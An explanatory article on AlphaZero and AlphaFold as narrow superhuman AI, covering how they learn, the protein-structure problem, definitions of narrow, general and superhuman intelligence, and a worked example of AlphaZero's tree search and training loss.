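# Narrow superhuman AI: how AlphaZero and AlphaFold surpass human experts and why their ability stays in one domain

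## What AlphaZero and AlphaFold are

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and the board game Go better than any human. AlphaFold is a computer program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical building blocks. Proteins are large molecules that carry out most of the chemistry of living cells. Both programs come from DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Writers on AI cite them as standard examples of systems that outdo human experts at one bounded task but cannot attempt anything else. Neither program can take in the other's inputs, such as a chess position or a protein.

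### How neural networks learn

Both programs use neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, done in layers, with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. The first layer takes numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the position of each piece on a board. It multiplies them by weights, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. The last layer gives the output. "Deep learning" means learning with networks of many layers.

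A network starts with random weights, so its output is useless at first. To train it, engineers feed in an input, measure how far the output is from a target, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this step, called gradient descent, up to millions of times. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers and the measure of error, but they do not write the weights. A person who reads the weights can learn very little about why the network gives a particular answer.

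The source of the targets varies from project to project. In supervised learning, they come from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right output, such as photographs marked "cat" or "no cat", or Go positions paired with the move a strong player chose. If training goes well, the network also gives sensible outputs for inputs outside those examples. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues pointed out that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data may limit how well a system that learns to copy experts can perform.

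In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. It acts and occasionally receives a reward, such as points in a video game, or +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at chess. Training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. A loss after eighty moves does not show which move was the mistake, so a program usually needs an enormous number of attempts. Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, a magazine history of DeepMind's work on proteins, explained that games suit this method because software can play them endlessly, does no harm by losing, and gets an unambiguous score. In two-player games, the program can also generate its own data through self-play, in which it plays against itself or an earlier version of itself.

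For any position on the board, AlphaZero's network gives two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each possible move. White has twenty legal first moves in chess, so the policy for the starting position is twenty numbers that add up to 1, with larger numbers for more promising moves. The value is a single number that estimates how the game will end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, defines the policy for move *a* in position *s* as pₐ = Pr(a | s) and the value as v ≈ E[z | s]. Here E means the expected, or average, value, and *z* is the result of the game, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. A value of 0.5 would fit a position that the player to move wins three times in four and otherwise loses, because 0.75 ×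 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. It would also fit a position that the player wins half the time and draws the other half.

Researchers track the strength of such programs with Elo ratings, a scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for tournament players. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If one player has rating R₁ and the other R₂, the first player's expected score per game is

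E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. Suppose the ratings are 2,000 and 1,800. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.32, and E comes to 1/1.32, or 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76 points from a hundred games, whether through 76 wins and 24 losses or through 52 wins and 48 draws. Ratings from separate pools of players do not line up, so a program with 3,000 points in a tournament among programs has not earned 3,000 on the scale of human chess.

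### The protein-structure problem

A protein is made as a chain of a few dozen to several thousand amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. The cell's DNA determines their order. The chain then folds, often within milliseconds, into a three-dimensional shape that determines what the protein can do, such as speed up a chemical reaction, build muscle or act as an antibody. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), the American scientist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein, let it refold, and found that it took exactly the same shape every time. He concluded in 1961 that the sequence of amino acids alone governs the structure.

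If Anfinsen was right, it should be possible to work out a protein's shape from its sequence, but not by trying every possible shape. Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a chain of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10⁴⁷ shapes, and a random search through them would last longer than the age of the universe.

Structure prediction takes a string of letters, one for each amino acid in a protein, and produces 3D coordinates for the protein's atoms. How the chain reaches that shape is a separate question, so *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its subject as only "the structure prediction component" of the protein folding problem. Newspapers tend to ignore this distinction and write that AlphaFold solved protein folding.

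Before AlphaFold, researchers who tried to compute protein structures took one of two approaches. Some simulated the physical forces between atoms, which proved unmanageable even for moderately sized proteins. Others compared a protein with its evolutionary relatives and tried to infer its structure from what had changed and what had stayed the same. According to Jumper and colleagues, both approaches usually fell far short of laboratory accuracy when nobody had already measured the structure of a close relative.

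Researchers had to determine protein structures in the laboratory, which is slow. In X-ray crystallography, the main method, they must first get millions of copies of the protein to form a crystal. This is tricky, and for some proteins the method does not work at all. They then fire X-rays at the crystal, in many cases from a particle accelerator the size of a stadium, and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Kahn cites a University of Toronto estimate of about twelve months and $120,000 for a single protein.

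The Protein Data Bank, the public repository for measured protein structures, held about 170,000 structures in late 2020. Many entries are near-duplicates, and Jumper and colleagues put the number of distinct proteins with a known structure at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences. Human proteins have had more attention than most, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of their amino acids.

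The field has had a fair test of its predictions since 1994, when John Moult, a biologist at the University of Maryland, started a contest called the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, the organisers ask laboratories to temporarily withhold structures they have just determined or are about to determine. Contestants receive the sequences and submit predicted structures, which assessors compare with the measured ones. The test is blind, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. CASP's main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs up to 100 for a perfect match, and Moult regards 90 or above as equivalent to a laboratory result. The seventeenth round closed to predictions on September 11, 2026, with tens of thousands of models from more than 100 research centres to assess (CASP, 2026).

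### From Deep Blue to the Nobel Prize

Computers overtook the best human chess players two decades before AlphaZero, using different methods. In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. IBM's company history page, *Deep Blue*, credits the win to brute force, as the machine could evaluate 200 million positions per second. Deep Blue also used human chess knowledge. IEEE Spectrum reported that its engineers designed the chips to recognise chess concepts such as lines of attack, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, count it among the engines that rely on thousands of rules handcrafted by strong players.

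Computers took longer to beat the best human players at Go than at chess. The Go board allows about 10¹⁷⁰ positions (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). In March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one (VentureBeat, 2018). AlphaGo had learned first by supervised learning from the moves of human experts and then by self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games and started from random moves.

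AlphaZero came soon afterwards, as a preprint in December 2017 and a full paper in *Science* in December 2018. It extended the method of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi, and again the designers supplied only the rules of each game. The name refers to both the training method and the systems it produced. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays Go cannot play chess.

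On a walk through Seoul during the match with Lee, Hassabis told Silver that DeepMind could now solve protein folding, and the company put together a small team that year. Its first AlphaFold entered CASP in 2018 and was the most accurate entrant, according to Google DeepMind (2020). For the 2020 round the team, now led by the computational physicist John Jumper, started over and built AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues called "a completely different model". Its predictions were close enough to the laboratory structures for CASP to declare the fifty-year-old problem solved, at least for single proteins.

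In 2024 DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs. That year Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team, as Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026).

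### Self-play against laboratory data

AlphaZero makes its own training data by playing against itself, and each finished game provides new positions with a known result. In the 2017 training runs, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and only 64 to adjust the neural network's weights. AlphaFold learns without self-play, from protein structures that laboratories have measured and from large databases of protein sequences.

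DeepMind's first instinct, Kahn reported, was to treat protein folding exactly like Go and use reinforcement learning. Hassabis told Kahn that the analogy broke down because folding is not a two-player game: "You're sort of playing against Nature." The lack of an opponent is probably a smaller problem than the difficulty of checking results. A program can play millions of games of Go on a computer, and the rules determine each winner immediately and for free. But reliably checking a proposed shape for a protein that nobody has measured requires laboratory work, which may take a year and cost $120,000.

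Supervised learning is also less limiting in protein structure prediction than in Go. A network trained to copy human moves also copies human mistakes. The labels in the Protein Data Bank are measurements of real proteins. They are subject to experimental error but depend little on anyone's skill at predicting shapes, so a network can learn from them to predict better than any biologist.

Many popular accounts blur the difference between how AlphaFold and DeepMind's game-playing systems learned. In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2021), Robert J. Marks went straight from DeepMind's use of reinforcement learning against Lee Sedol to saying that "Protein folding is a game." Marks was talking about Foldit, an online puzzle in which human volunteers earn points for plausible folds, but a listener could easily conclude that AlphaFold learned the way AlphaGo did.

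DeepMind's own writing can mislead readers about how AlphaFold learned. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) ended with the hope that "similar techniques" might work on protein folding. In 2026, Hassabis described AlphaFold as a sequel to AlphaGo and wrote of applying AlphaGo's "groundbreaking approach" to other sciences. That is fair as company history, since DeepMind built both systems out of deep neural networks and Silver co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper. But the program Hassabis names as AlphaGo's most direct descendant is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements and, unlike AlphaFold, uses AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search.

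One step in the training of AlphaFold 2 resembles a system making its own data. After training a network on laboratory structures, Jumper and colleagues used it to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences. They kept the predictions in which the network had high confidence and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured structures. This procedure, called self-distillation, improved accuracy considerably. It is still very different from AlphaZero's self-play, where the rules determine who won each game, however badly it was played. Self-distillation has no such outside check on the added examples, so a confident prediction can be wrong, and the network that made it was itself trained on laboratory data.

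## What "narrow" and "superhuman" mean

AlphaZero and AlphaFold are both superhuman narrow AI. A trained system is narrow if it performs well on one task, or a small family of tasks, and cannot attempt others. A general system can attempt many unrelated tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than every human on a stated measure.

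### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023, in *Position*) proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The grid rates performance by percentile among adults who already have the skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent in it.

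| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
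| 4: Exceptional | at least 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish (a chess program) | none |

Deep Blue and AlphaGo are only at Level 4, perhaps because each lost a game in the match that made it famous. In the general column, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, so it can be superhuman at a few things and still rate low. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are not good at everything. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), starts to fill this gap with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

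A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve that term for systems with superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". They explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each is superhuman in a single domain.

Morris and colleagues ask whether a system beats every individual, whereas Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to beat large groups of experts. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. The date matters because better tools make people more capable. Without some such limit, humans could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

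### A formula for general intelligence

The grid sorts systems into boxes. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had earlier tried to give every possible system a single number. Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, and both men are among the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

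Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions. An environment μ, such as a game, a puzzle or a maze, receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. The set E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

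Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

A simple example with four environments shows how the formula scores specialists, using complexities invented to keep the arithmetic short. The specialist plays perfect chess but gets no reward in the other three environments, which are easy. The generalist gets half the possible reward in each of those three and none at chess.

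| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The paying button alternates | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guess a coin that favours heads | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4096 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 1/4096, or about 0.0002. The generalist scores 0.5 × (1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32), or about 0.109, 448 times as much. The shortest real program for chess and an opponent would be far longer than 12 bits, so the true gap would be wider. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, picks the best-looking action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

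The specialist scores low here both because it can do only one task and because that task is complex. With equal weights, the specialist would average 0.25 and the generalist 0.375, a much smaller gap. A different specialist that mastered only the first button game would score 0.125 and beat the generalist. The formula therefore does not measure breadth alone.

Nobody can calculate the real score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition. A practical test could only approximate it by trying an agent on a sample of environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula's weights.

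Hutter himself raised a more technical objection, which is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, known to mathematicians as the "reference machine". In a language that describes chess in one bit, chess would have a weight of ½, and the chess specialist above would score 0.5 and win easily. Legg and Hutter knew the ranking could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

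*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that any policy a computer can follow, however foolish, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. The construction puts a large weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from the favoured policy. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum on the new one. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". The formula therefore does not give each system one objective score, but the reference machines are contrived, so the result does not mean that Deep Blue has general ability.

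### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because engineers can "buy" it by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. His extreme example is a program that stores a good action for each situation it has met and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar one. Given unlimited examples, such a program could master any video game while barely being able to generalise.

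Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from those it has already met. This explains why chess skill impresses people in a human and should impress them less in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, while a machine may have acquired the skill in another way. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that this efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

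On Chollet's account, AlphaZero's skill came from vast numbers of self-play games and AlphaFold's from decades of other people's laboratory work. Both programs can also handle cases they were not trained on. Go has too many positions for any computer to store, so AlphaZero must evaluate positions it has never encountered, and AlphaFold 2 predicted structures at CASP that were not yet public. Chollet calls this local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind. Broad generalisation would cover a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

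Chollet also warns against confusing a process with its product. When a programmer solves a puzzle and writes the solution as code, the intelligence belongs to the programmer, not the code. Similarly, AlphaZero's training method is fairly general, but each network it produced is narrow. The statement "AlphaZero plays three games" describes the method.

Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. AlphaZero's engineers could enter the new rules and retrain it without working out any new strategy themselves. But unlike Kasparov, the old network would not adapt on its own.

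AlphaZero's chess network should be compared with a single trained language model, since both are the results of training. The language model can attempt thousands of unrelated tasks with one set of weights, while the chess network can only play chess. Genewein and colleagues point out a similar distinction for AIXI, which is a learning algorithm and so should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure rather than with a finished model.

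### Hard cases

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do little else. Its performance alone would put it at Level 5, beside AlphaZero. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI, which fits badly with their own principle that definitions should be based on capabilities and not processes. The word "trained" in the definition of a narrow system excludes the calculator, but it also excludes Deep Blue, which relied on hand-built chess knowledge and which almost everyone calls narrow AI.

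A chess endgame table lists every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and gives the result under perfect play. A program fills it in by working backwards from the checkmates. The finished table never makes a mistake, so it outplays every grandmaster in these positions, yet it has learned nothing. Chollet says that a program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possibility does not generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it. The table does not generalise either, for the same reason.

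The table is optimal as well as superhuman. Optimal play means that no opponent can get a better result than the position allows. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess because it plays better than people, but we can infer little from that about how close it is to optimal play. Nobody can measure the gap, because no complete table exists for the full game. An optimal player also wouldn't necessarily get the best results against people. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally correct, but some set traps that a human may fall into.

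Superhuman performance is usually measured as an average, which can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a Go program beats professionals in 99 games out of 100 and loses only when the opponent tries one odd plan. Its average score is 99%, but it scores zero against an opponent who knows the plan. The average is Σ p(x) s(x), where p(x) is how often opponents use plan x and s(x) is the program's score against it. Worst-case performance is the smallest s(x), however rare that plan is.

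OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, had this problem. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Chollet reports that when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably. People have since beaten superhuman Go programs in a similar way. OpenAI Five also played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, so any claim that it was superhuman could apply only to that version.

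With AlphaFold, the difficulty is a different one: deciding which humans to compare it with. Scientists don't work out the coordinates of a protein's atoms just by reading its sequence of several hundred letters. Foldit players perhaps come closest, but they use software. Morris and colleagues call AlphaFold superhuman because it predicts structures from sequences "above the level of the world's top scientists". If the comparison is with unaided humans, AlphaFold surpasses them, but this is as uninteresting as a calculator surpassing them at arithmetic.

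AlphaFold is better compared with other programs and with laboratory experiments. AlphaFold 2 clearly beat the other programs at CASP in 2020. It is far faster and cheaper than experiments, but it cannot beat them on CASP's measure, because a perfect score means matching the structure found by experiment. Morris and colleagues raise the general problem of whether people in such comparisons should be allowed to use tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. Biologists normally use tools to work out protein structures, so describing AlphaFold as "more accurate than any earlier program, and often close to experiment" tells them more than calling it "superhuman".

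### Are humans general?

People who contrast narrow AI with general intelligence usually treat humans as the example of generality. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejected this on a podcast in late 2025. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said, and he called the generality of the human mind an illusion. As one example, he said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

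Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that a general system's design could in theory let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation. On chess, Hassabis found it more remarkable that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented the game at all.

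LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They accept the distinction between universal and general intelligence but say that humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice this because they cannot see their own blind spots. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not very hard to write a program that plays much better.

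Chollet had already described a measurable blind spot in human intelligence. People do almost as well as possible at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet concluded that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", for the sort of tasks that humans meet. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms. They would replace the goal of AGI with that of building systems that learn important new tasks quickly, and they argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones.

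Much of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A method that beats another on some problems must therefore do worse on others. But Chollet pointed out that the theorem counts all possible problems equally, including endless ones with no pattern, and real problems do not occur in those proportions. So a method could still be good at most of what people care about, even though none can be best at everything imaginable.

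Both sides use unhelpful standards. With unlimited time and paper, a patient person could carry out AlphaZero's calculations by hand, so a standard that ignores time and memory makes almost anyone a superhuman Go player. If "general" means good at all possible problems, no finite system qualifies, and the word cannot distinguish Carlsen from a chess program. Carlsen can also cook, drive and learn a language. The definition of a general system given above requires only that kind of range, which humans have and AlphaZero lacks.

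### Against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that minds can't be placed on a single line from narrow AI through humans to superintelligence. They also treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments. But there are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them, so equally plausible scoring models will give the same system very different scores. Leike and Hutter's theorem establishes a version of this point for one particular formula.

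Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles human intelligence and "strange" if it does not. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman ability in some areas, poor performance in others, and sometimes brilliance and absurd mistakes within the same task. A single result is therefore weak evidence about a system's overall ability. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too and fall for optical illusions. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a language model has the broad abilities that may go with such a score in a person.

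Chilson and Schwitzgebel also see no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence, since every intelligence has some limits and some breadth. Borderline cases are therefore unavoidable, but AlphaZero and AlphaFold are not among them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". We can see this without a universal scale by comparing the few tasks a chess program can attempt with the very many a person can.

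## How AlphaZero learns by playing itself

To learn a game, AlphaZero starts with a neural network that has random weights. It plays games against itself, choosing each move with a search guided by the network. It then trains the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, and repeats the process with the updated network. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in almost the same way.

### What the designers supplied

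AlphaZero had no book of openings and no table of what each piece is worth. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of the games that they did build in:

- The rules, in the form of a simulator. It gives the legal moves in any position, the position that follows each move, and the result when the game is over.
- A way of encoding the board as grids of numbers.
- A way of encoding moves, which reflects how the pieces move.
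- The typical number of legal moves in each game, which sets the amount of random noise in the search.
- A maximum length for games. Chess and shogi games that go past it count as draws.

For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Twelve grids show where each side's six kinds of piece stand, with a 1 for an occupied square and a 0 for an empty one. Two more show whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these fourteen grids for the current position and each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The other seven grids cover the player's colour, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress, since fifty such moves make a draw.

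The policy output covers 4,672 conceivable chess moves, or 73 for each of the 64 squares a piece could start from. Each set of 73 includes 56 moves in a straight line (up to seven squares in eight directions), 8 knight moves, and 9 pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. Most of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. With this encoding, the network doesn't have to learn how a knight moves, but it isn't given any information about which moves are good. When Silver and colleagues replaced the encoding with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

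A Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero doesn't do this, because chess pawns move in only one direction. People dispute whether a program with all this built in starts from nothing. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to plan without a simulator.

The network passes its input through dozens of layers that each combine the numbers at neighbouring points on the board. It then splits into two branches, one for the policy and one for the value.

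### The tree search

Before choosing a move, AlphaZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the network's estimate of the position's value instead.

The search consists of many short passes, called simulations. Each starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The program adds that position to the tree, and the network gives it a policy and a value. If the game has ended at that position, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. It then passes the value back up the path and updates the average for every move on it. The sign flips at each level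 because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

At each position on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average of all the values found after move *a*, or 0 if the search has not tried it. P(a) is the probability that the network's policy gives the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. It starts at 1.25, according to settings that DeepMind's Matthew Lai posted in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on a computer-chess forum.

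The second part of the score is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the policy rates highly and shrinks each time the search tries them. Early in the search, the bonus dominates, so the policy guides the search. As visits build up, the average value counts for more. The same rule chooses the opponent's moves, using values from the opponent's side, so the search spends most of its time on strong replies.

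When the simulations finish, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, which might be based on a single overly high evaluation.

Stockfish and other conventional chess programs of the time used alpha-beta search, which picks the best reply for each side and carries the value at the end of that line back to the current position. One badly wrong evaluation can therefore decide the move. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors then tend to cancel out.

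### One position by hand

Suppose a position has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the network's policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let *c* be 1, and let ties go to the move with the higher probability. The evaluations in this table are invented, but the scores are calculated using the rule.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | New evaluation | Visits to A, B, C |
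|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.4 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.5 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | +0.4 | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 | B | +0.4 | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.24 | B | +0.4 | 2, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B | +0.4 | 2, 6, 0 |
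| 9 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.28 | B | +0.4 | 2, 7, 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.30 | B | +0.4 | 2, 8, 0 |

In the first simulation N is 0, so every score is 0 and the tie goes to A. In the second, A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × √1/2 = 0.5 and the search tries it again. This time it looks one move further and finds a strong reply for the opponent, worth −0.4 to the player. A's average drops to −0.1. In the third simulation A scores −0.1 + 0.6 × √2/3 = 0.18, while B, still untried, scores 0.3 × √2 = 0.42. The search therefore tries B, finds that it leads to a good position, and keeps choosing it.

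Meanwhile, A's bonus grows because N rises while A's visit count stays at 2. In the eleventh simulation, A would score 0.53 and B 0.51, so the search would try A again. If the averages for A and B stayed the same, the search would not try C until simulation 24.

After ten simulations, the shares of the visits are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, which become the policy's new training target. The network had given A twice the probability of B, and training now pushes it towards giving B four times the probability of A.

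### Self-play and retraining

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move of every game, and the same network plays both sides. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, because always playing the most-visited move would repeat the same few games. In the example, it would play A one time in five. It also mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each search. The noise makes up a quarter of the mixture and gives moves to which the network assigned low probabilities a chance of a visit.

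The program stores three things for every position in a finished game: the position itself, the visit shares π, and the final result *z* for the player whose turn it was. It then draws batches of positions at random from recent games and adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. A position may lead to a win in one game and a loss in another, and the squared error over many games is smallest when *v* equals the average result. The second term measures the mismatch between the policy *p* and the visit shares. The third is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by 0.0001. This penalty on large weights makes the network less likely to memorise individual positions.

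Suppose the network's value for the position in the example was 0.1 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is −(0.2 × log 0.6 + 0.8 × log 0.3), or about 1.07 with natural logarithms. If training shifted the policy to 0.5, 0.42 and 0.08, the second term would fall to 0.83. It reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the policy matches the visit shares exactly. In practice, each weight update reduces the average loss over 4,096 positions, so the network mostly learns patterns that help in many positions.

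### Why the loop improves play

The search usually chooses better moves than the network's policy does, because it examines the positions that follow the moves the policy suggests. Training the network to imitate the search gives the policy part of this improvement, so the next search starts from a better policy. In the example, the search would try B in its first simulation after this training, and could spend its time on the positions after B. The network's value estimates improve too, because the training games come from stronger play.

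At first, both of the network's outputs are meaningless. The only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine who won a finished game. The network can therefore learn first about positions near the end of a game. Once it values those correctly, a search from slightly earlier positions can reach them, so the network can learn to value the earlier positions too, and so on back through the game.

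Researchers call this kind of step policy improvement. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition that the new policy must do at least as well as the old one from every position, and better from at least one. Moving probability towards moves with higher values guarantees this if the values are exact. In the example, the old policy's average value is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06, and the new policy's is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.30.

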